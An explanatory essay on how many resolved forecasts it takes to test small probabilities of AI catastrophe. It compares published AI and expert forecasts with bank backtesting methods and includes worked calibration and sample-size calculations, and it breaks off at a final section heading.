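# How much track record is needed to trust forecasts of rare AI catastrophes

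## Forecasts of AI catastrophe and what it would mean to check them

An AI catastrophe here is an event with AI as its proximate cause that kills at least 10% of the world's population, today more than 800 million people. A forecast of AI catastrophe is an estimate of the probability that such an event will happen within a stated period. None has happened so far, but research groups collect forecasts from AI specialists, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments and, more recently, AI systems. The probabilities given for the next few years are often below 1%. Deciding whether to believe such low probabilities is partly a statistical problem of working out how many earlier forecasts would have to come out right first, and on what kind of question.

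### The forecasts in circulation

Two prominent sets of forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and machines predict. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) uses forecasts from AI models alone. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which announced the project on 11 September, describes an ensemble of the four eligible models that score highest on an index of general capability, with no more than one from each model family. The first four were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Every week, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The headline figure is the unweighted median of the four answers.

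The human numbers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who answer questions every month. The panel's ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the wording of the panel's question, which differs a little from AIRO's. The question covers an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, counting only people already alive at the start of that period.

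| Horizon | AIRO: median of four AI models, September 2026 | LEAP: median expert, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | no figure |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

Individual forecasts vary widely around the medians. On the same question in the same round, Opus 5's forecast for 2050 was 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra's was 7.5%. The definition of catastrophe matters at least as much. Respondents to *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a survey of 272 experts, put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10% under business as usual, but the survey counted any outcome with at least a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. AIRO and LEAP also include questions about the risk if AI progressed faster or slower. A 2022 tournament on existential risk had already collected similar long-range forecasts from specialists and skilled forecasters.

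Nobody can yet use outcomes to tell which of these numbers is best. The same difficulty affects predictions of when AI will match people at most work. The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) says that the field "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration". A question is resolved when its outcome is known, so forecasts of it can be scored. A forecaster's track record is the set of resolved questions they forecast, together with the probabilities they gave in advance.

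### Calibration, sharpness and scores

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens.

*Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) formally sets out a weaker and a stronger version of that idea. Let *p* be the stated probability, and let *Y* = 1 if the event happens. A forecaster has marginal calibration if the average forecast equals the overall frequency, so that P(*Y* = 1) = E[*p*]. Auto-calibration requires the forecast to match the frequency at every level of *p* that the forecaster uses, so that P(*Y* = 1 | *p*) = *p*. Auto-calibration implies marginal calibration, but not the reverse.

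Suppose a forecaster answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, giving a probability of 1% to half of them and 19% to the rest. These forecasts imply about 5 events in the low group and 95 in the high group. If 20 events happen in the low group and 80 in the high group, the total still matches the 100 expected, so the forecaster is right on average. But the events given a 1% chance happened 4% of the time, and someone who used those 1% forecasts to decide how much insurance to buy would have bought far too little.

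For yes-or-no questions, we can at least check auto-calibration by grouping forecasts by stated probability and comparing each group with its outcomes. But the definitions of Resin and colleagues are purely theoretical and do not specify how many outcomes a group needs for the comparison to be informative.

A forecaster can easily be calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Another who says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and whose forecasts come true at those rates, is equally calibrated but much more useful because those forecasts are sharper. Sharpness is the degree to which forecasts move away from the middle towards 0 or 1.

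A scoring rule combines both qualities in a single number. The Brier score of one forecast is

(*p* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster's score is the average over all questions. The constant 30% forecast earns 0.21 in the long run, the sharper colleague 0.09. The logarithmic score, in the version where lower is again better, is

−ln *p* if the event happened, −ln(1 − *p*) if it did not.

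The two rules penalize confident mistakes differently. If a forecast gives a 1% probability to something that then happens, the Brier penalty is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. The logarithmic penalty is 4.6, and it grows without limit as the stated probability approaches zero.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For the Brier score, if a forecaster believes the probability is *q* and reports *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when *p* = *q*.

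### Tests, false alarms and power

Even an ideal forecaster's record will look slightly off, because observed frequencies vary by chance. A statistical test sets in advance how large a gap between predicted and observed frequencies counts as evidence of error. Its false-alarm rate is the chance that it wrongly indicates that a calibrated forecaster is miscalibrated, and its power is the chance that it detects a real error of a given size.

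Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a 10% chance, and a test declares the forecaster overoptimistic if 16 or more of them happen. If 10% is correct, the test gives a false alarm about 4% of the time. It catches the error 87% of the time if the real rate is 20%, but only 43% of the time if the real rate is 15%, so a forecaster who understates the danger by a third will pass more often than not.

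We can conclude little from a forecaster passing a test unless we know the test's power, which is the probability that it rejects a bad forecaster. A test that never rejected anyone would be useless even though it raised no false alarms, because every bad forecaster would pass.

### Three things that trust can mean

Trusting AIRO's 0.47% could mean believing that the forecaster is calibrated in general, that the forecaster is calibrated at very small probabilities, or that this one number is about right. A track record supports the first claim best, the second much less, and the third hardly at all.

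General calibration is easy to check because every resolved question adds evidence. Among events forecast at 30% or 70%, many happen and many don't, so a few hundred such forecasts are enough to identify a badly overconfident forecaster.

Most of that record is not direct evidence of calibration at small probabilities. Only questions that received small probabilities are, and they produce few events. If the forecasts in the earlier example were 1% instead of 10%, the expected number of events in 100 questions would be one. With four or more events counted as failure, the false-alarm rate is about 2%, but the test detects a real rate double the stated one only 14% of the time. At 10%, it detected the same relative error 87% of the time with the same number of questions. A person who is careful at 30% may also be careful at 0.3%, but that is an assumption about how skill carries over. The 1,000-question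 example above shows that a good overall average is compatible with a fourfold error at the low end.

The claim about a single number is even harder to check, and a longer record would not solve the problem, because calibration is a property of groups of forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5% to each of 1,000 questions, and five come true. A better-informed rival might have given 0.1% to 800 of them and 2.1% to the other 200, which also gives an expected total of five. The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but wrong by a factor of four or five on every question.

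The outcome will not settle much either, because the question of whether AI will have caused a catastrophe by 2050 resolves only once. Suppose an observer finds AIRO's 6% and the expert panel's 2% equally credible, and ignores the small difference in wording. If there is no catastrophe by 2050, which has a probability of 94% on one view and 98% on the other, the observer's confidence in the lower figure should rise from 50% to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.94), or 51%, after 24 years of waiting. A catastrophe would shift the balance further, to 75% in favour of the 6%. AIRO's weekly updates do not help, since every new forecast for 2050 can only be checked against the same outcome.

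### What results on ordinary questions support

The case for listening to AI forecasters rests on their strong recent results with everyday questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a benchmark, ForecastBench, that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional past accuracy. It uses "dataset questions", which software generates from series such as share prices and economic statistics, and "market questions", which come from prediction platforms. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41). If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed in 41% of cases. The system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters'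 median forecast on market questions.

One weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that they had worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise them. The institute lists the old human baseline as a caveat and has planned a new round of human forecasts.

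Metaculus, a forecasting platform, recruits new human forecasters to compete against bots. In its spring 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters competed against a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The bots scored 1.25 points per question lower than the professionals, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 lower to 2.37 higher. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that it was 0.26 by summer, with a p-value of 0.935. Individual bots are also doing well. De Neufville (2026), who works with one of the AI forecasting companies, noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August a bot led the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, and that AI agents held five of the top ten places.

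Metaculus warns against reading its spring result as a tie. The interval reflects so much variation from question to question that a true gap of about 3.6 points would reach statistical significance only around half the time. The tournament had enough statistical power to detect the 20-point gap of 2025, but not enough to reliably detect a modest one. The bots have clearly improved a great deal, but it is still uncertain whether they have caught up entirely.

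If two forecasters have equal scores, they are about equally accurate on the questions asked. That is good, though indirect, evidence of general calibration, because a badly calibrated forecaster would have trouble keeping up. Some of this evidence also comes from systems set up differently from AIRO's four models. The systems that the institute named in July came from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, and Cassi's is a pipeline that generates sub-questions, filters news and combines several models.

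The results are much less informative about small probabilities, although ForecastBench contains some. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous reanalysis of 423,396 resolved market forecasts, Dominus (2026) found that half of the market questions had a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1. But forecasts in the band near 0 can be as high as 5%, which is ten times AIRO's figure for 2030 and 500 times its figure for the next 12 months, so a good average across the band could hide large errors at its lower edge. The superforecasters' side of the comparison also rests on just 57 resolved market questions and 521 dataset questions.

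Another difficulty is that the question set gave forecasters a recent market price. Copying that price would score 70.93 on the benchmark's index, where answering 50% to everything scores 50. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 68.1 when they saw the price and 51.5 when they did not. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better once Dominus corrected for the false positives expected from 527 tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing significantly better. Because other people had singled out those two beforehand, Dominus also reports their uncorrected results, which favour them over the price. For most entries, the market score largely reflects how well a forecaster used an estimate that thousands of traders had already refined. A model asked about AI catastrophe by 2050 can look up experts' guesses, but no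 one has been able to check how accurate market prices are for such events.

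## How banks backtest models of rare losses

Banks face a similar problem but have far more data. A bank's risk model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in 100, and the bank finds out every evening whether it did. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervisors, made this comparison part of international bank regulation in its *Supervisory framework for the use of 'backtesting'* (1996). The committee lets banks calculate their capital with their own models only if those models pass a backtest, a statistical comparison of their past forecasts with the outcomes. Banks and statisticians have since developed tests that show how much a year of daily results can reveal about a stated rate of 1%, and how quickly that evidence shrinks at smaller rates.

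### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

Suppose a bank holds a $10 billion portfolio of bonds and derivatives. On 99% of days the portfolio either gains money or loses at most $20 million. On 0.8% of days it loses $30 million. On the remaining 0.2%, about one trading day every two years, it loses $100 million.

The portfolio's value-at-risk at the 99% level is $20 million, the smallest limit that the daily loss stays within at least 99% of the time. A day with a loss above the limit is an exceedance. Expected shortfall is the average loss on the worst 1% of days:

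0.8 × $30 million + 0.2 × $100 million = $44 million.

Value-at-risk does not depend on how large the exceedances are. If the worst loss were $500 million instead of $100 million, value-at-risk would still be $20 million, but expected shortfall would rise to $124 million. For this reason, the capital rules published by the Bank for International Settlements now use expected shortfall, at the 97.5% level. But the current backtesting rules, set out in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, still test a bank's overall model by counting exceedances of value-at-risk at the 99% level. Although regulators set capital by the severity of rare losses, they check the models mainly by how often such losses occur, which is much easier to test.

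### Counting exceedances

The oldest of the standard tests, which Kupiec proposed in 1995, asks whether the number of exceedances fits the stated rate. Kratz, Lok and McNeil (2016), in *Multinomial VaR Backtests*, describe it as a likelihood-ratio test. Let *n* be the number of days, *x* the number of exceedances and *p* the stated rate. The test statistic is

LR = 2 [ *x* ln( (*x*/*n*) / *p* ) + (*n* − *x*) ln( (1 − *x*/*n*) / (1 − *p*) ) ].

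The statistic measures how much better the observed rate, *x*/*n*, fits the record than the stated rate does. It is zero when the two rates are equal. If the model is correct and the record is long, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time, so a tester who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate rejects the model when it is higher than that.

Over 250 trading days, roughly a year, a stated rate of 1% implies 2.5 exceedances. Suppose a bank has five, twice as many. Then

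LR = 2 [ 5 ln 2 + 245 ln(0.98/0.99) ] = 2 (3.466 − 2.487) = 1.96,

and the model passes. Six exceedances give 3.56, which is still a pass, and seven give 5.50, which is a failure. A year without any exceedances also fails, with 5.03, because the test works in both directions and treats an overcautious model as wrong too.

The 3.84 cut-off is accurate only for long records. Over 250 days, a correct model fails 9.5% of the time instead of 5%, because it fails if it produces no exceedances (an 8.1% chance) or seven or more (1.4%). Even so, the test has little power, and a model whose true exceedance rate is 2%, double the stated rate, fails only about 24% of the time. More data would make such a model much easier to detect. Over 1,000 days, 20 exceedances against an expected 10 give a statistic of 7.83, a clear failure, although five in 250 days, the same 2% rate, would pass.

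The Basel rules use a simpler count. Zero to four exceedances in 250 days put a bank in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone, and ten or more in the red zone. The probabilities behind these boundaries, published in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, give the following chances of landing in each zone.

| True exceedance rate (stated rate: 1%) | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
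|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A correct model leaves the green zone about 11% of the time, and a model with twice the stated exceedance rate stays in it about 44% of the time. Moving the boundary would reduce one of these errors but increase the other. Rejecting models after a single exceedance would fail 91.9% of correct models, while requiring seven would pass 37.5% of models with three times the stated rate. The committee chose zones because it concluded that no single threshold keeps both errors low.

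The zones also let the penalty grow with the evidence against the model. In the green zone, the bank's capital requirement includes a multiplier of 1.50. A fifth exceedance raises it to 1.70, a ninth to 1.92, and a tenth to 2.00, at which point the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use the model. The first increase is based on a rough calculation. Five exceedances in 250 days suggest a true rate of 2%, and if losses follow a normal distribution, the loss exceeded on 1% of days is about 1.14 times the loss exceeded on 2%. The committee notes that a distribution with more extreme losses could require a larger correction.

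Individual trading desks get much more leeway. A desk has to give up its own model only after more than 12 exceedances at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, within 12 months. A correct model would produce about 2.5 and 6.25 exceedances on average, respectively.

### When exceedances cluster

Both Kupiec's count and the Basel zones ignore when exceedances occur. Five exceedances in one week count the same as five in different months, although the bad week is more dangerous because the bank has to absorb all five losses before it can raise new capital. Clusters often mean that a model reacts too slowly when markets become turbulent. A comment in *Panel Discussion* criticized the 1996 framework for treating a year of 250 trading days as 250 independent experiments.

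If a model is correct and updates its limit every day, an exceedance today should not make another one tomorrow more likely. Christoffersen's test, from 1998, checks this as well as the overall rate. It estimates the exceedance rate separately for days that follow a quiet day and days that follow an exceedance, then compares how well two separate rates and one common rate explain the record:

LR(independence) = 2 [ ln *L*(two rates) − ln *L*(one rate) ],

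where *L* is the probability of the observed sequence under the estimated rates. Values above 3.84 again count as evidence against the model at the 5% level.

The bank with five exceedances in 250 days passed Kupiec's test with a statistic of 1.96. Its independence statistic is about 0.2 if no two exceedances fall on consecutive days, about 3.2 if exactly two do, and about 31 if all five do. The 3.2 is not quite enough to reject independence. The full test adds the independence statistic to Kupiec's and fails the model if the total exceeds 5.99, so the bank passes easily in the first case and fails by a wide margin in the last.

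However, the test compares each day only with the day before. Five exceedances on alternate days within two weeks would give the same 0.2 as five spread across the year. Kratz and colleagues describe later tests that use the gaps between exceedances and can detect such clusters.

### Why severity is harder to test than frequency

All of these tests reduce each day to a yes or a no. They are easy to apply to any portfolio because, under a correct model, the probability of a yes is exactly 1% whatever the distribution of losses. *Regression Based Expected Shortfall Backtesting* (Dimitriadis and Bayer, 2019) points out that expected shortfall has no such yes-or-no sequence. To judge whether an average loss of $44 million is plausible, a tester needs to know how much the losses in that average vary.

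There is also much less data, because days without an exceedance provide almost no information about the size of exceedances. At the 99% level, that leaves about 2.5 useful observations a year. In the example portfolio, the largest loss happens on 0.2% of days, so about 61% of years do not contain one. After such a year, the bank's record would look the same whether that loss would have been $100 million or $500 million.

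Comparing two forecasters is also difficult, because no scoring rule can rank forecasts of expected shortfall alone, although a suitable rule can rank forecasts of value-at-risk. The two measures can instead be scored as a pair, as Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015) discuss in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*. Kratz and colleagues report a growing consensus that checking one forecaster against outcomes is a separate problem from ranking rival forecasts, and that reasonable methods exist for such checks. They note that some people took the missing scoring rule to mean that expected shortfall could not be backtested at all.

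Their own method is to count exceedances at several levels at once. With four levels starting at 97.5%, the limits are the value-at-risk forecasts at 97.5%, 98.125%, 98.75% and 99.375%. Expected shortfall at 97.5% is roughly the average of these four limits, so a model that gets all of them right should also get expected shortfall about right. The limits divide the days into a large group with no exceedance and four bands of increasingly large losses, each of which should contain 0.625% of days. A multinomial test, the many-category version of a test on yes-or-no counts, then compares the number of days in each group with the expected number. The simplest version uses Pearson's statistic,

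*S* = sum over groups of (observed − expected)² / expected.

Over 250 days, each band should contain about 1.56 days. Suppose two banks each exceed the lowest limit on six days. From the lowest band to the highest, the first bank has two, one, two and one of these days, and the second has none, none, one and five. Both banks pass a simple count at 97.5%, since 6.25 exceedances were expected. Pearson's statistic is 0.65 for the first bank and 10.9 for the second, and the 5% cut-off is 9.49, so the second bank's model fails. The cut-off is only approximate when expected counts are this small, and Kratz and colleagues also consider a version of the test that corrects for this. In their simulations, tests with four or more levels were much better than a simple count at detecting models that got the tail wrong.

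But the highest band has no upper limit, so a multinomial test can show that too many losses are large, but not how large the largest ones are. In the example portfolio, losses of $100 million and $500 million both fall into that band and count the same.

Dimitriadis and Bayer use the actual sizes. They fit a line that relates true expected shortfall to the bank's forecasts:

expected shortfall = *a* + *b* × forecast.

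If the forecasts are right, the intercept *a* is 0 and the slope *b* is 1. Forecasts that are always 20% too low would give a slope of 1.25, because the true value is 1.25 times the forecast. Forecasts that swing more than the risk does would give a slope below 1. No scoring rule exists for expected shortfall alone, so the method has to fit a second line for value-at-risk at the same time. One version of the test uses the expected-shortfall forecasts for both lines, so the bank has to supply only those forecasts and the returns. Earlier tests also required forecasts of value-at-risk, volatility or the whole distribution, which regulators may not receive.

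Another version fixes the slope at 1 and tests only the intercept, so it can check for underestimated risk alone. This is useful to regulators because banks can save capital by reporting too little risk but gain nothing by reporting too much. In simulations, the regression tests beat two older kinds of test in almost every setting. They also caught some errors that the older tests missed completely, such as a bank reporting its risk at the wrong probability level. The regression tests still depend on estimating the average size of rare losses from the few that have happened.

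### Betting against the model

The tests so far assume that the tester fixes the length of the record in advance. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, illustrate the drawback with a weather forecaster who plans to check a new model after a year. If she notices after six months that the model is badly biased, she cannot validly run an ordinary test then, because its false-alarm rate holds only if the data did not influence when she stopped. If she waits, an opposite bias in the second half of the year may cancel out the first.

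E-values solve this by treating a test as a bet against the model. An e-value is the payout on a $1 stake, where the payout is never negative and averages at most $1 if the model is right. Nobody can then expect to make money by betting against a correct model, so a bettor who becomes rich has found evidence that the model is wrong. If *M* is the bettor's wealth, *E* the day's payout per dollar and λ the fraction of wealth staked, then

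new *M* = *M* × (1 − λ + λ*E*).

The bettor can base λ on everything that has happened so far, but must choose it before the day's result is known. If the model is correct, a bettor who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. A tester can therefore check every day and reject the model as soon as the bettor's wealth reaches $20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

For a stated exceedance rate of 1%, a fair bet pays $100 per dollar staked if there is an exceedance and nothing otherwise. Suppose the bettor starts with $1 and always stakes 1% of current wealth. A quiet day multiplies wealth by 0.99, and an exceedance multiplies it by 1.99. If five exceedances happen in the first 40 days, the bettor has about $22, which is above the $20 needed to reject the model, so the tester can reject it at once. If the same five are spread over 250 days, the bettor ends the year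 with $2.66, which is weak evidence. If the true rate is 2%, wealth grows by about 0.4% a day on average, so reaching $20 takes roughly three years.

The same idea extends to expected shortfall. Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, study a bet introduced by Wang, Wang and Ziegel that pays nothing unless the loss *x* exceeds the value-at-risk forecast *v*. When it does, the payout depends on how far the loss exceeds *v*, relative to the gap between *v* and the expected-shortfall forecast *s*:

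*E* = (*x* − *v*) / [ (1 − level) × (*s* − *v*) ].

For the example portfolio, with *v* at $20 million and *s* at $44 million, the bet pays about 42 on a $30 million loss and about 333 on a $100 million loss. These losses have probabilities of 0.8% and 0.2%, so the average payout is 1, as it should be for a fair bet. If the worst loss is really $500 million, the bet pays 2,000 on it and the average payout rises to 4.3, which favours the bettor. Unlike the multinomial test, this method can distinguish a $100 million loss from a $500 million one, but only if such a loss happens during the test.

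The choice of betting strategy matters when errors cluster. In one simulation, Oestmann and Dickhaus made volatility rise and fall over time while the forecaster assumed it was constant. Wealth rose above 3.5 within 1,000 days in 36% of runs when the strategy learned from all past days, and in 65% when it learned only from the latest 50.

The threshold of 3.5 is a rule of thumb, used because 20 is very strict in practice. In tests of a correct model with normally distributed losses over 1,000 days, wealth passed 20 in only 0.16% of runs. It passed 3.5 in 3.7%, closer to the intended 5%, but the lower threshold lacks the mathematical guarantee. In October, *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) removed the need for a value-at-risk forecast, though the bettor's wealth can't grow as fast without one.

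### How many days the tests need

Oestmann and Dickhaus also simulated how many days it takes to detect a model that understates expected shortfall. The results below are for 80% power and a threshold of 3.5. "Heavy-tailed" means Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which resembles the normal distribution but produces extreme values more often.

| True losses | Error in the forecasts | Days needed, 95% level | Days needed, 99% level |
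|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Gap between expected shortfall and value-at-risk reported at half its true size | 722 | 3,670 |
| Heavy-tailed | Same error | 867 | 4,406 |
| Normal | Both measures reported 10% too low | 974 | 1,708 |
| Heavy-tailed | Forecaster assumes normal losses | 3,058 | 1,218 |

In the first row, the test needs 722 trading days (less than three years) at the 95% level but 3,670 (almost 15 years) at the 99% level. Only exceedances can make the bettor money, and a correct 99% limit produces them one-fifth as often as a correct 95% limit. Correct limits would produce about 36 exceedances in the shorter period and 37 in the longer one, so the test needs nearly the same amount of evidence at both levels but takes about five times as long to collect it at the 99% level. The heavy-tailed case in the second row follows the same pattern, with about 43 exceedances at one level and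 44 at the other.

These waits are long partly because the error is small. For normal losses at the 99% level, halving the gap lowers the reported expected shortfall by only about 6%. Larger errors are easier to find. If a model reports both measures at half their true size, exceedances become so common that 46 days are enough to detect the error at the 99% level.

In the last row, a forecaster who mistakes heavy-tailed losses for normal ones understates expected shortfall by about 8% at the 95% level but by more than a fifth at the 99% level. The larger error takes fewer days to detect, even though exceedances are rarer at the 99% level. Testing at a less extreme level therefore gives more data but may miss the most serious errors.

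At the 99.9% level, 6,000 days, or 24 years, produce only about six exceedances. In most of the simulations with a correct value-at-risk forecast at this level, the test did not reach 80% power with that many days, even when the forecaster reported the gap at a tenth of its true size or less. Oestmann and Dickhaus ran longer simulations for a gap reported at half its true size, using a favourable case in which all exceedances are equally large. The test then needed 12,139 days, or almost 49 years.

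They also prove that no number of days can guarantee detection, because the missing risk may come from an event too rare to appear in the record. Suppose that in the example portfolio one day in 10,000 brings a loss of $5 billion instead of $100 million. The true expected shortfall rises to $93 million, while the bank's figure stays at $44 million. But the $5 billion loss has only a 2.5% chance of appearing in a year's backtest, and the other days look exactly as before. A bank can reduce this danger by studying what its portfolio would lose in a crisis.

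### What banks have and forecasters of AI catastrophe lack

Banks get a new outcome every trading day, or about 250 a year. At a stated rate of 1%, this produces a few exceedances a year, and even then the Basel test has a 44% chance of passing a model that is wrong by a factor of two. AIRO's probability of an AI catastrophe within 12 months is 0.01%, a hundred times smaller, and each year provides only one outcome. Finance has a similar problem when it forecasts over long horizons. Kratz and colleagues note that the European Union's insurance rules base capital on the 99.5% value-at-risk of a whole year's losses. An insurer with a perfect model would exceed that limit about once in 200 years, so its own record of annual losses is little help in checking whether the limit is right.

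Banks also make the same kind of forecast every day. Backtests compare each one-day forecast with that day's loss, and the Basel rules try to exclude other influences. One of the two required comparisons uses the loss the bank would have made if it had left the previous evening's positions unchanged, and both leave out fees and commissions. The Basel Committee argues that comparisons over longer periods would probably not be meaningful, because banks change their portfolios too much in that time. A forecast of AI catastrophe by 2050 covers 24 years in which the technology, its users and the safeguards around it will all change. To get a larger sample, a tester has to combine that forecast with forecasts of other events, and then decide how far accuracy on those is evidence of accuracy on this one.

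Finally, a bank can test a new version of its model on past data. It can feed in old market prices, compare the resulting limits with what the portfolio would have lost, and have a year's backtest ready before it uses the model. The Basel rules require a one-year backtesting report before a supervisor approves a model. Human experts cannot forecast 2008 again as if they did not know what happened next, and an AI model has a similar problem with any period its training data covers. AIRO also replaces its models as more capable ones appear, so part of its short record will come from forecasters it no longer uses.

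## How many resolved questions a small probability needs

Suppose a tester had a long list of resolved, independent questions about rare events, all with the same stated probability *p*. No forecaster of AI catastrophe has such a list today. How much the tester could learn from it depends mostly on the expected number of events, which is the number of questions times *p*. A thousand questions at 1% and 100,000 questions at 0.01% both have ten expected events, and they are about equally good for detecting that the stated probability is wrong by a given factor. The tester can therefore calculate how many questions a task needs by dividing the required number of expected events by *p*. Correlated outcomes would usually increase the number of questions needed.

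### When nothing happens

When a list of questions about rare events is short, often none of the events will have happened. Graves (2025), in *A series of posts on understanding Martin Bland’s ‘Detecting a single event’*, gives the example of a side effect that affects 1% of patients. In a trial of 100 patients, there is a 36.6% chance that nobody has it. A record with no events is therefore compatible with a real risk, and the tester has to work out how large that risk could be.

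If the true rate is *r*, the chance that *n* independent questions produce no event is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*nr*).

This chance falls to 5% when *nr* = ln 20, which is almost 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a record with no events would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. Statisticians therefore use 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on the rate and call this the rule of three. After 300 questions without an event, the bound is 1%. Supporting a claim of "below 0.1%" takes about 3,000 such questions, and "below 0.01%" takes about 30,000. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/*n*.

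The rule applies only when none of the events happened. If one happened, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and if two happened, to about 6.3/*n*. Supporting the claim "below 0.1%" then takes about 4,700 questions with one event, or 6,300 with two.

The rule also supports only an upper limit on the rate, not the forecast itself. Suppose a forecaster gave 0.1% to each of 3,000 questions and none of the events happened. The tester can now rule out rates above 0.1% with 95% confidence. But if the true rate were exactly 0.1%, there would be three events on average and only a 5% chance of none, so the same record is also evidence that the forecaster's 0.1% was too high.

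For the same reason, a tester is unlikely to establish a ceiling close to the true rate. The chance that 3,000 questions will pass without an event is only 22% if the true rate is 0.05%, half the ceiling, and 74% if it is 0.01%, a tenth of the ceiling.

### Forecasts that are too low and forecasts that are too high

A tester usually wants to know whether a stated probability is wrong by enough to matter. Suppose the forecaster says 1% but the true rate is 3%, and the tester wants a false-alarm rate of at most 5% and a power of 80%. For rare independent events, the number that happen follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is *m*, the probability of exactly *k* events is

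e^(−*m*) *m*^*k* / *k*!.

A 1% forecast on each of about 300 questions implies three events. If the forecast is right, seven or more will happen only about 3.5% of the time, so a tester can reject it when there are at least seven. If the true rate is 3%, nine events are expected, and seven or more will happen about 80% of the time. To detect that the true rate is three times the forecast, a tester therefore needs enough questions for the forecast to imply about three events.

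The table gives the results of the same calculation for other errors, rounded to two figures.

| True rate compared with the stated probability | Expected events needed | Questions at 1% | Questions at 0.1% | Questions at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as high | 0.3 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 3 times as high | 3.0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Twice as high | 9.1 | 910 | 9,100 | 91,000 |
| Half as high | 19 | 1,900 | 19,000 | 190,000 |
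| A third as high | 9.2 | 920 | 9,200 | 92,000 |
| A tenth as high | 4.7 | 470 | 4,700 | 47,000 |

Thirty questions forecast at 1% can be enough to detect a forecaster who understates the risk by a factor of ten, but several hundred will probably not be enough to detect one who overstates it by the same factor. The gap is smaller for errors of a factor of two, but overstatement still takes more than twice as many questions to detect.

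One reason is that multiplying a rate by a given factor changes the expected count more than dividing it by the same factor. With nine expected events, chance typically moves the count by about three in either direction. Doubling the true rate adds nine events, three times that variation, while halving it removes only four or five, about one and a half times that variation.

The other reason is that a count cannot fall below zero. If a forecast implies fewer than three expected events, the chance of seeing none is more than 5% even when the forecast is correct, so no result could reject it as too high at the 5% level. This holds even if the true risk is zero. Rejecting a forecast as too low requires no such minimum. If a forecaster says 0.01% and the true rate is 1%, a single event is enough to reject the forecast, and 161 questions give an 80% chance of seeing at least one.

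A short record is therefore most useful for detecting forecasters who greatly understate the risk. With 300 questions forecast at 0.1% each, the tester rejects the forecasts if two or more events happen. This test detects a tenfold understatement 80% of the time, a threefold one 23% of the time and a twofold one 12% of the time. It cannot detect overstatement, because the most likely result is no events both for a calibrated forecaster (74%) and for one who overstates the risk tenfold (97%).

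Existing records are short by this standard. The superforecasters' results on ForecastBench cover 578 resolved questions. If these questions had all been independent, each with a stated probability of 1%, the expected number of events would have been 5.8. A test on that record would almost always detect a true rate three times the stated one, but it would miss a doubled rate about two times in five. If the stated probability had been 0.1% throughout, the test would miss a tripled rate three times in four.

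Real forecasters state many different probabilities, and a tester can add them up to get the expected number of events, but the larger probabilities dominate the total. Suppose a record contains 300 questions at 1% and 1,000 at 0.01%. It has 3.1 expected events, of which 3.0 come from the questions at 1%. That total is large enough to catch a threefold error that affects all the forecasts. But if only the 0.01% forecasts are three times too low, the expected total rises to just 3.3, a change too small to detect.

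### How many worlds it would take to compare the published forecasts

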